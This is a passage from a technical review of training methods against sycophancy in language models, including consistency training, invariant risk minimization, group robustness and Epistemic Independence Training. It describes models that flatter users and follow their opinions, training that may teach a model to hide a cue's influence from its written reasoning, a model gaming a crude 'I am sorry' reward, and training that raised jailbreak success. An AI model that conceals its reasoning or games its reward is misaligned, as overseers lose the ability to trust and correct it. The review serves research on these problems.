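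The prompt pairs also differed from those in the earlier experiment. The clean prompt asked for a calculation, while the cued prompt asked whether the user's result was right. A response to the clean prompt therefore doesn't necessarily answer the cued one, whereas adding "I like answer A" to a multiple-choice question leaves the task the same.

The effect of consistency training also depends on the model's earlier training. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 and fell by an average of 0.2 points in instruction-tuned versions. The risk of increasing sycophancy therefore seems greatest when a developer applies consistency training before the model has learned to be a reasonable assistant. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

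Another precaution is to check the clean responses. Irpan and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They kept only examples in which the model refused the clean request. A developer could filter opinion data similarly, but would need correct answers or a reliable judge, and so would lose much of the appeal of training without labels.

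Training a model to copy good behaviour can still make it less safe. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to teach a Gemma model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The model became calmer, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that it had learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should refuse.

### Can training hide the opinion's influence?

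Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to look for problems. A sentence such as "The user seems sure that it's B, so I'll go with B" shows that the opinion affected the answer. BCT trains the model to copy a response to a prompt with no opinion in it, so that response never mentions one. The training therefore discourages both following the opinion and mentioning it. A model could learn to stop mentioning the opinion while still following it.

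Mentioning the user's opinion is also sometimes useful to them. If someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good response might explain that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital. BCT trains the model to copy a response generated without the user's opinion, which is unlikely to address the mistake.

Chua and colleagues designed BCT to make written reasoning more trustworthy, on the grounds that reducing a cue's influence leaves less for the reasoning to hide. They measured how often a model reasoned coherently to the wrong answer suggested by a cue, an error that a reader would struggle to spot. This happened in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU before training and 15.1% afterwards. Concealment was hardly measurable in that model, because it mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the cases where it gave the suggested answer before BCT, and in none afterwards.

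Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for concealment directly and proposed RMCT to avoid it. RMCT samples many responses to each prompt and compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. If that rate is *p* on the cued prompt and *p*<sub>ref</sub> on the clean one, each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

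*r* = −(*p* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)(*T* − *p*),

where *T* is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer in 40% of responses to the cued prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one. A response with the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the suggested answer less common. Once the two rates match, every response gets a reward of zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can discuss the user's opinion without a direct penalty.

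The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on questions that came with a cue, which was someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They tested both models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, using that cue and five others, including a user's suggestion. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only RMCT reduced the average effect for gpt-oss-20b.

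To detect concealment, Imran and colleagues took the questions on which adding the cue made the model switch to the suggested answer. They counted a response as mentioning the cue if it contained anything that would make no sense without it. BCT greatly reduced mentions in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the new ones. Mentions stayed near their original level in a control trained only on clean prompts. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, although it reduced mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b.

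Part of the fall in mentions under BCT could be due to chance. The researchers sampled one response to each prompt, so some answers switched without any influence from the cue. As training weakens a cue, these chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain. But this can't easily explain the result for gpt-oss-20b on the new cues, because BCT left the average rate of switching about the same while mentions fell. Those cues were apparently still changing the model's answers, but its reasoning mentioned them less often.

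Like BCT, OPCT should make the model less likely to refer to the user's opinion. The teacher's input doesn't include that opinion, so the teacher gives a low probability to any sentence that refers to it.

Scoring only the final answer does not guarantee open reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways it can fail. A model that learns to produce acceptable answers may generalise and make its reasoning look acceptable too. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning can make a rewarded answer more likely, and training then reinforces that style of reasoning as well.

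RMCT needs fewer training questions than BCT but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions instead of 2,048, but sampled 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in all. They suggest a developer could add a separate reward for mentioning the cue, though they rewarded only matching rates in their experiments.

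## Can invariant risk minimization find the right features?

Counterfactual augmentation and consistency training both require a developer to insert, replace or delete the opinion in a prompt. This is easy when a user writes "I think it's B" and much harder when they only hint at a view. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) works without these edits, but it requires questions with known answers from groups of users whose opinions are correct at different rates. It treats each group as an environment and keeps only features whose link to the correct answer is the same in all of them.

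### A worked example

Suppose every question has two possible answers, each correct half of the time. There are two equally large environments. The users in one are specialists, who are right 90% of the time, and the users in the other are students, who are right 70% of the time. In both environments, the question's content points to the correct answer 75% of the time, whether or not the user is right.

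Ordinary training pools the data, in which users are right 80% of the time. The user is right and the content misleading in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. The model therefore does best by always giving the user's answer, which is right 80% of the time. If users are later right only 20% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to 20%.

IRM compares the environments instead of pooling them. A specialist who disagrees with the content is right 75% of the time, but a student who disagrees with it is right only 44% of the time. No single rule for these disagreements is best in both environments, so a representation that includes the opinion fails IRM's test, while one of the content alone passes. The resulting predictor is right 75% of the time whoever the users are, but with specialists it is 15 percentage points less accurate than a predictor that uses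 their opinions.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment of almost the same form. They trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and flipped 25% of the labels, so that the digit's shape, like the content above, predicted the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. On the test images, ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy, IRM reached 66.9%, and a network trained on images without colour reached 73.0%. In the training environments, IRM was less accurate than ordinary training, at 70.8% against 87.4%.

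### From the two-level problem to a penalty

IRM has an outer and an inner problem:

minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> *R*<sup>e</sup>(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to *w* ∈ argmin<sub>*v*</sub> *R*<sup>e</sup>(*v* ∘ Φ) for every training environment *e*.

Here Φ converts the question and the opinion into a representation, *w* converts the representation into an answer, and *w* ∘ Φ applies Φ and then *w*. *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss in environment *e*, and *v* ranges over the classifiers the developer could have used instead of *w*. The outer problem is to minimize the total loss, and the inner one requires *w* to be the best classifier on Φ in each environment separately. Solving this directly is impractical because checking each candidate Φ means training a new classifier for every environment.

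Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> [*R*<sup>e</sup>(Φ) + λ ‖∇<sub>*w*|*w*=1</sub> *R*<sup>e</sup>(*w* · Φ)‖²] over Φ.

Now Φ produces the prediction itself, as a score, and *w* is only a number that multiplies the score. ∇ is the derivative of the loss with respect to *w* at *w* = 1. If this derivative isn't zero in some environment, the model would do better there by scaling all its scores up or down. λ sets how heavily this penalty is weighted relative to accuracy.

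In the worked example, we can code the two answers as +1 and −1 and use half the squared difference between score and truth as the loss. An opinion model, which relies only on the user's answer, does best on the pooled data by giving that answer a score of 0.6. The derivative is 0.6² − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.12 for specialists, with whom the model should be more confident, and 0.6² − 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.12 for students, with whom it should be less confident. A content model that gives the content's answer a score of 0.5 has a derivative of zero for both groups. The total losses are 0.64 for the opinion model and 0.75 for the content model, so ordinary training selects the opinion model. The penalty adds 0.0288λ to the opinion model's total and nothing to the content model's, so the content model has the lower total once λ exceeds about 3.8.

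### Keeping the opinion when reliability is known

IRM discards the opinion in this example because the representation doesn't indicate who is speaking. Suppose the model can also observe the user's reliability, *r*. When the user disagrees with the content, the probability that the user is right then depends only on *r*, in the same way in every environment. A representation of the content, the opinion and *r* therefore passes IRM's test. The best classifier on it follows the threshold rule for a single question and switches to the user's answer when *r* exceeds 0.75.

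| Predictor | Specialists (90% right) | Students (70% right) | New users (20% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Content only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Content, opinion and reliability | 90% | 75% | 80% |

The last figure exceeds 75% because, on a two-option question, the best response to a user who is wrong 80% of the time is to choose the option they reject.

However, IRM only compares representations that occur in more than one environment. If every specialist has a reliability of 0.9 and every student 0.7, no value of *r* occurs in both, and the test doesn't restrict the model. The model could use *r* to identify the environment and learn an unrelated rule for each, and training wouldn't determine what it should do at 0.2. The developer would need users of varied reliability within each environment.

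The sign of reliability must also predict correctness equally well in every environment. Suppose people who say "I'm a doctor" are right 90% of the time on a platform that checks credentials and 65% of the time on an anonymous forum. IRM would tend to discard the claim as a feature, but it could retain how often each user had been right in the past.

### Early doubts

Within two years of IRM's publication, researchers had found weaknesses in its theory, its penalty and the evidence that it beats ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied how many environments IRM needs. It divided the features behind the data into invariant ones and *environmental* ones, whose link to the label varies between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only when there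 are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features passes IRM's invariance test with a lower loss, so IRM selects it instead.

This condition is hard to meet for opinions. A prompt can convey an opinion through its wording, its position, the user's certainty and their claimed expertise. The link between each of these and the truth may vary separately, in which case two populations of users would be too few.

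The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on inputs unlike those data. This difference barely changes the penalty, because such inputs almost never occur in training. If a new environment is far from the training ones and reverses the link between the spurious features and the label, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero. A language model with the same flaw would ignore a user's opinion when it is phrased in familiar ways, such as "I think it's B", and follow it when it is phrased differently. The proof shows that such a predictor can score well on IRM's objective, but not that training would produce it.

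The penalty in IRMv1 can also fail to select the invariant predictor, even in data as simple as the worked example. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses such a case. In terms of opinions, the content is right 90% of the time, and users are right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The table shows the probability that each predictor gives to the content's answer, and its average loss in a new environment where users are right only 10% of the time.

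| Predictor | User agrees with content | User disagrees | Loss with new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly invariant | 90% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 97% | 72% | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 98% | 65% | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the content's answer, so they are equally accurate, but the opinion changes the IRMv1 predictor's confidence the most. The penalty measures only whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss. A model that is overconfident when the user agrees and underconfident when the user disagrees can avoid the penalty because the two errors cancel. Adding more environments doesn't solve this if users are still right more than about 72% of the time on average.

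When the content is 75% accurate, as in the worked example, the penalty finds the invariant predictor. But Kamath and colleagues' equations have false solutions of this kind whenever the content is right more than about 85% of the time, as it is for current models on many factual questions. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

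Random variation in the data causes a further problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which, in the same terms, the content was right 75% of the time and users were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. They then changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. The strict form of the penalty, with an unlimited λ, then produced a predictor that gave even odds on every question. A moderate λ is less sensitive to such changes, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

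A developer can't just pick the λ that gives the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In the worked example, this would favour the model that follows the user, which scores 80% there, against 75% for the model that doesn't. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to make such choices. A developer could hold out a whole environment instead, but would then need at least three, because IRM must compare two during training.

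Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training, implemented carefully with a large network and varied versions of the images, performed as well as the best methods. On four of the datasets, it beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. These results are only limited evidence about opinions, because in six of the seven datasets the environments change how the images look without changing which label is right for a given image. Only the coloured digits have a feature whose link to the label changes, as the link between opinions and correct answers does.

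### Newer evidence from text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) gave IRM a more favourable test on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film descriptions) and created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, the shortcut depended on the label. They inserted a neutral word, such as "sun" or "moon", throughout each text, and the word matched the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, the same rates as for the students and specialists above. A user's opinion is a similar kind of shortcut, because the correct answer influences it. The other two kinds came from a hidden common cause and from biased selection of examples.

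When the researchers reversed each shortcut at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With inserted words as the shortcut, ordinary training was 11.7% accurate at predicting whether readers had found a book review helpful, and IRM was 67.2% accurate. On data like the training data, IRM was less accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. IRM had no advantage when the shortcut was equally strong in both environments. Even a small difference in strength often helped, and larger differences tended to help more.

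The method also worked on a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation for testing. With the method, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%.

Their test with actors' names is closer to the problem of opinions, because a name already has associations that may bear on the answer. They added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. IRM reduced this drop to 14.6 points with λ = 10 and 4.9 points with λ = 100. The 4.9-point figure may overstate the improvement, since it averages effects on positive and negative reviews that partly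 cancel. The stronger penalty also lowered accuracy on reviews with no added name from 75.9% to 71.6%.

These experiments leave out much of the difficulty of training an assistant. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on the output of a small pretrained language model, so the model's internal representation couldn't change. They also chose their usual λ by its accuracy under the reversed link, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the future users. Discarding a cue does no harm when it always points to the wrong answer, so the main tests couldn't show how much accuracy IRM would lose if users were often right.

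### From environments to prompt framings

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted this family of methods to the post-training of a language model in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They started from *risk extrapolation* (V-REx; Krueger and colleagues, 2020), which penalises the variance of the loss across environments rather than testing whether one classifier is best in all of them. In the worked example, V-REx penalises a model that follows the user, because it is wrong 10% of the time with specialists and 30% with students. It doesn't penalise a content-only model, which is wrong 25% of the time with both groups.

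In this work, the environments are different framings of the same request. Some are multiple-choice or true/false questions, which a program can mark reliably. Others are open-ended, including jailbreak framings, and depend on a judge model that can make mistakes. If *R*<sub>a</sub> is the loss on the checkable framing and *R*<sub>o</sub> the loss on the open-ended one, V-REx minimises

½(*R*<sub>a</sub> + *R*<sub>o</sub>) + (λ/4)(*R*<sub>a</sub> − *R*<sub>o</sub>)².

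The model can shrink the gap by getting worse on the questions it does well on. Suppose *R*<sub>a</sub> is 0.1, *R*<sub>o</sub> is 0.4 and λ is 5. The total is 0.25 + 1.25 × 0.09 ≈ 0.363. If *R*<sub>a</sub> rises to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.350. Training can therefore reward the model for making more mistakes on the questions whose marking is most trustworthy. This becomes possible once λ exceeds 1/(*R*<sub>o</sub> − *R*<sub>a</sub>), which is about 3.3 here.

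The remedy is *anchor invariance regularization* (AIR), which replaces the variance with

λ(*R*<sub>o</sub> − stop[*R*<sub>a</sub>])².

The *stop* operation treats the current value of *R*<sub>a</sub> as a constant when calculating the update. The checkable framing therefore serves as an anchor, and the penalty pulls the open-ended loss towards the anchor's loss without directly changing the latter. Performance on the anchor can still change, because both framings use the same model parameters.

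Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral and mathematical problems with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, which both score a response relative to others for the same prompt. They counted a problem as solved only if the model handled every framing of it correctly. GPT-5.2 handled 85% of new safety prompts correctly but, by this strict measure, solved only 26% of the underlying problems. The table shows the share of problems solved when the researchers generated the test prompts with different models and procedures from those used for training.

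| Training | Safety | Moral | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |
| GSPO | 16.7% | 19.1% | 54.9% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 12.8% | 11.8% | 45.1% |
| GSPO with AIR | 63.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |

AIR greatly improved performance on safety and moral problems, while V-REx reduced it. On prompts like those in training, V-REx lowered GRPO's safety score from 71.2% to 35.4%, but its mathematics score only from 64.6% to 60.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to grading, because a program can check most mathematical answers however the prompt is framed.

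They also replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". A model trained with GRPO alone learned to earn this reward without becoming safe. A model trained with AIR also earned the reward, but a proper judge still rated its responses as safe, because the anchors were still marked reliably.

The experiment tests prompt framings, not users' opinions. Every framing of a request calls for the same behaviour, so full invariance is the right goal, and none of the problems depends on whether the user is likely to be right. A developer could adapt AIR by using the clean prompt as the anchor and prompts with opinions as the variants. But AIR penalises differences from the anchor in both directions, so if a well-informed user's correction raised the model's accuracy above the anchor, AIR would push it back down. This guards against inflated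 scores from a faulty judge, but with reliable marking it would penalise justified updating.

### What could serve as environments for opinions?

The developer needs sources that differ in how often users are right but not in how the question relates to the answer. The table gives some candidates. Splitting a company's chat logs at random would not work, because users would be equally reliable in every part.

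| Environments | Why reliability might differ | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and public versions of a product | Professionals know more about their field | They may also ask harder questions |
| Subject areas | Users know some subjects better than others | So does the model |
| Countries or languages | Different misconceptions are common | The correct answer may differ, as in law |
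| The same questions with assigned opinions | The developer sets the reliability | The opinions may look artificial |

Differences in difficulty between environments are a serious problem. If a question's content points to the right answer 60% of the time on professionals' questions and 80% on the public's, the link between content and truth also varies, and IRM may discard the content along with the opinion. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that differences in the balance of labels cause a related problem. If "Yes" is correct more often in one environment than in another, the best prediction from the same evidence can change, even though the evidence relates to the answer in the same way.

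Dividing the data by whether the user was right would maximize the difference in the user's reliability between groups, but it can make the content look unstable. Suppose the model answers 75% of questions correctly from their content, the user answers 60% correctly, and both are right on 55%. The model is then right on 92% of the questions the user gets right and 50% of those the user gets wrong. This gap arises only because some questions are hard for both.

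Assigning opinions to a fixed set of questions avoids these problems, and there is some evidence that environments work better when researchers build them for the purpose. Dranker, He and Belinkov, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found that it helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when the environments differed in how common a known bias was. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, also built their own environments, by rewriting each reasoning problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logic. They consider IRM and V-REx hard to scale to large language models, so they suppressed parameter updates that conflicted across the four versions.

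But a developer who can assign opinions at 90% and 70% reliability can also assign them at random, as Wei and colleagues did. On two-option questions, the opinion then doesn't help predict the correct answer, and a model can learn to ignore it through ordinary training, without a penalty or a choice of λ. IRM is more useful for opinions that a developer can't easily find or edit, such as a leading question or a hint about what the user hopes to hear. The developer doesn't have to label these cues, but does need environments in which their link to the truth differs, and those have to come from real users whose questions have known answers.

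## Do group robustness and balanced data help?

A developer who knows the correct answers can sort the training examples by whether the user was right, rather than look for environments, and give more weight to those where the user was wrong. In image and text classification, this has often raised accuracy in the neglected group by tens of percentage points. The closest test on language models used claims about what most people think, and its gains are less certain.

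### The worst group

Suppose a training set has 1,000 two-option questions, and the user is right on 900 of them. A model that always agrees with the user is 90% accurate on average, but 0% accurate on the 100 questions where the user is wrong. If the question's content points to the correct answer 75% of the time in both groups, a model that relies on content alone is 75% accurate in each. Its average accuracy is 15 points lower than the agreeing model's, but its worst-group accuracy is 75 points higher.

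Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimise max<sub>g</sub> *R*<sub>g</sub>(θ) over θ,

where *R*<sub>g</sub> is the average loss in group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues solve this by keeping a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> for each group. At each step, the algorithm takes an example from some group, calculates its loss ℓ, and updates that group's weight:

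*q*<sub>g</sub> ← *q*<sub>g</sub> *e*<sup>ηℓ</sup>,

where η is a step size. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then makes an ordinary update to the model, multiplied by *q*<sub>g</sub>. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the model.

In the example, the weights start at the groups' shares of the data, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is the error rate, η is 0.1, and both weights change at every step. As long as the model always agrees with the user, only the group with mistaken users has any loss, and its weight grows from 10% to 25% in 11 steps. After that, the model has a lower weighted loss if it follows the content when the content conflicts with the opinion. Once it does, both groups have an error rate of 25% and the weights stop changing.

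This works because the two groups are equally hard, which real groups may not be. In the earlier case, the user is right 60% of the time, and a content-only model is 92% accurate where the user is right and 50% accurate where the user is wrong. Group DRO keeps adding weight to the group where the user is wrong, and the only way to improve there is to contradict users even when the content supports them. The solution with the highest worst-group accuracy rejects about 29% of the answers that both the content and the user favour. This raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 65% but lowers overall accuracy from 75% to 65%. Fixed equal weights would avoid this, because an answer favoured by both is still more likely to be right than wrong when the groups count equally.

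Large networks can also memorise the small group. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted almost every training image but were only 41.1% accurate on the worst group of new images. Training loss was close to zero in every group, so Group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritise. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented memorisation, and Group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Stopping training early had a similar effect. A language model could memorise 100 corrections of mistaken users without learning to correct other mistaken users.

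Group DRO also assumes that the examples in each group represent that group well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) points out that this assumption often fails for small groups, and extends the method to cover shifts within a group. If all 100 mistaken users in the training data write "I think it's B", plain Group DRO does not protect against a user who only hints at B.

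### Simpler methods

The simplest alternative is to balance the groups before training. A developer can keep the 100 examples with mistaken users and a random 100 of the other 900, or keep all 1,000 and count each mistaken-user example nine times. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that such balancing matched the best methods of the time. They also found that knowing each example's group mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

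If the groups are unknown, a first model's mistakes can help to find them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated. In the example above, a first model that always agrees would be wrong on exactly the 100 cases where the user is mistaken. On the bird photographs, the first model got 87.5% of the worst group wrong, but that group made up only 19.1% of its errors. The method also needs some examples with known groups to choose its settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the birds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

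This method is less useful for stated opinions, because when the user has named an answer and the developer knows the correct one, the developer can identify the group by comparing them. It could be more useful for opinions that users only imply.

A third approach, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), is to train a network normally, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small balanced set. The researchers had found that networks often learn the right feature but give it too little weight. One network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds was 38.4% accurate on its worst group, but 94% accurate when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

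The table shows the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The third task is to classify the relation between two sentences, where words such as "never" wrongly suggest a contradiction.

| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Repeating a first model's errors | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Equal groups by subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
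| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Retraining the last layer seems the least likely of these methods to suit a language model. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and that using features from every layer gave better results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion begins to affect the computation well before the model retrieves an answer, so the correct answer may already be weakly represented before the last layer can restore it.

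These methods also do worse when the minority group is very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Group DRO and last-layer retraining on nine image datasets. Eight of these had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group. Even with correct group labels, Group DRO raised accuracy averaged over the groups by only 6.6 points across the nine datasets, and last-layer retraining raised it by 4.2. Adding edited images in which only the misleading feature had changed raised it by 19.4 points.

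The comparison put Group DRO and last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased, although developers normally use it from the start of training, and they retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. The editing method had the advantage of using a model trained on unbiased data. Each minority group had only two validation images, so choosing the best version of any method was partly luck. Still, the result favours editing when the important cases are rare, and a stated opinion is much easier to edit than a photograph.

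Some work on preference training uses "group" in another sense. *Group robust preference optimization* and *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) aim to serve each of several groups of people whose preferences differ. If one group likes assistants to agree with it, serving that group could preserve the behaviour a developer is trying to remove.

### Epistemic Independence Training

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, applied balancing to language models with a method they call *Epistemic Independence Training* (EIT). Each question had two answer options, followed by a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option B is better". The claim supported the correct answer in half of the training examples and the wrong one in the other half.

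They trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on 4,637 exam questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. The reward had three parts:

- *Format* gave 0.1 for written reasoning followed by a readable answer.
- *Accuracy* gave 1 for a correct answer.
- *Independence* depended on the cue. If the cue was wrong, the model gained 0.5 for resisting it and lost 0.5 for following it. If the cue was right, the model lost 0.3 for rejecting it and gained nothing extra for giving the correct answer.

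For a properly formatted response, the total rewards are as follows.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Cue is wrong | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The best policy under this reward still depends slightly on the cue, although Wang and colleagues argue that it must ignore it. Being correct is worth 1.3 when the cue is right and 2.0 when it is wrong, which has the same effect as giving the wrong-cue group 2.0/3.3 ≈ 61% of the weight. A model therefore earns more, on average, by giving the cued answer only if its confidence in that answer exceeds 61%. If it is 55% confident, it earns more by choosing the other option. The data are balanced, but the reward slightly favours contradicting the majority on hard questions.

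The researchers tested the models on 432 questions from four other subjects, with the trained cue and with three cues not used in training. The three new cues were a claim that experts or research supported an option (authority), an irrelevant remark, such as one about someone's hobbies (distraction), and a swap in the order of the options (position). *Robustness* is the share of answers that stayed the same when the researchers added the cue. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training.

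| Cue | Accuracy, right cue | Accuracy, wrong cue | Robustness, right cue | Robustness, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority (trained) | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% | 90.4% → 89.7% | 63.6% → 80.0% |
| Authority | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% | 87.9% → 84.2% | 68.5% → 72.9% |
| Distraction | 78.8% → 77.5% | 45.9% → 85.0% | 62.1% → 72.3% | 40.6% → 79.7% |

Accuracy on clean prompts rose from 77.0% to 84.4%. When the prompt included a wrong majority claim, the trained model also beat an untrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 75.2%. The training didn't remove the model's preference for the first option. When the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

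Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on example responses that resisted the cue. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised robustness to a wrong majority claim to only 68.8%. In a sample of 50 responses, 89% included a statement about thinking independently, but only 12% checked the answer by calculation or argument, compared with 91% with EIT.

### How far does the resistance carry over?

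The largest improvement in the table, on distractions, is also the most doubtful. The four starting figures for this model match those for a separate validation set to within 0.1 points, although the two sets cover different subjects, which looks like a copying error. The same model also started much higher than 40.6% on other tests. Its robustness to distractions was 96.2% on medical questions, 90.5% on common sense questions and 91.4% on exam questions with ten options, so EIT had little room to improve it.

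The evidence on authority cues is mixed. The gain in the table is small, but when an authority gave a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 43.0% on the common-sense questions and from 41.5% to 50.5% on the medical questions. The trained model still repeated the authority's wrong answer about half of the time or more. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters also improved, from 25.4% to 38.7%, when the majority was said to favor a wrong answer, but this is still worse than guessing between two options.

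To check whether EIT makes models dismiss good sources, Wang and colleagues added authority claims that were always correct. These raised the original model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 12.7. The researchers conclude that the trained model verifies claims instead of rejecting them all. But a model that accepted every authority claim would also have done well, because every claim in this test was correct. The result is evidence against full invariance, since a model that ignored authority claims would not have improved.

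Another weakness is that much of what the robustness measure counts as failure to resist the cue may be ordinary variation between responses. When the majority was wrong, 20% of the trained model's answers differed from its answers to the clean prompts, but accuracy was only 1.1 points lower. If both figures cover the same questions, about 10.5% of answers moved to the majority's option and 9.5% moved away from it.

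### Why wrong cues alone are not enough

Changing the training data gave the clearest result. When every majority claim in training was wrong, the 4-billion-parameter model's robustness to wrong claims rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, slightly higher than with balanced data. But its robustness to right claims fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model had learned to avoid the majority's answer, so it abandoned correct answers that the majority shared. A test with only wrong claims would have ranked this model above the one trained on balanced data.

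Balanced data were not sufficient either. Training on the balanced data with a reward only for accuracy left the results about the same as before training. Removing just the independence reward lowered robustness to wrong claims from 80.0% to 65.8%. The accuracy-only result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cue loses its influence once it stops predicting the reward, because the cue did not predict the reward in that run. The independence reward may have helped by increasing the difference between right and wrong answers, or by giving wrong cues more weight. An experiment with equal bonuses for right and wrong cues could separate these explanations.

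### The comparison with Group DRO and IRM

Wang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with Group DRO and with IRM. The table shows the results with wrong cues.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robustness, claimed majority | Robustness, authority | Robustness, distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.819 | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.771 |
| IRM | 0.823 | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.785 |
| EIT | 0.844 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.797 |

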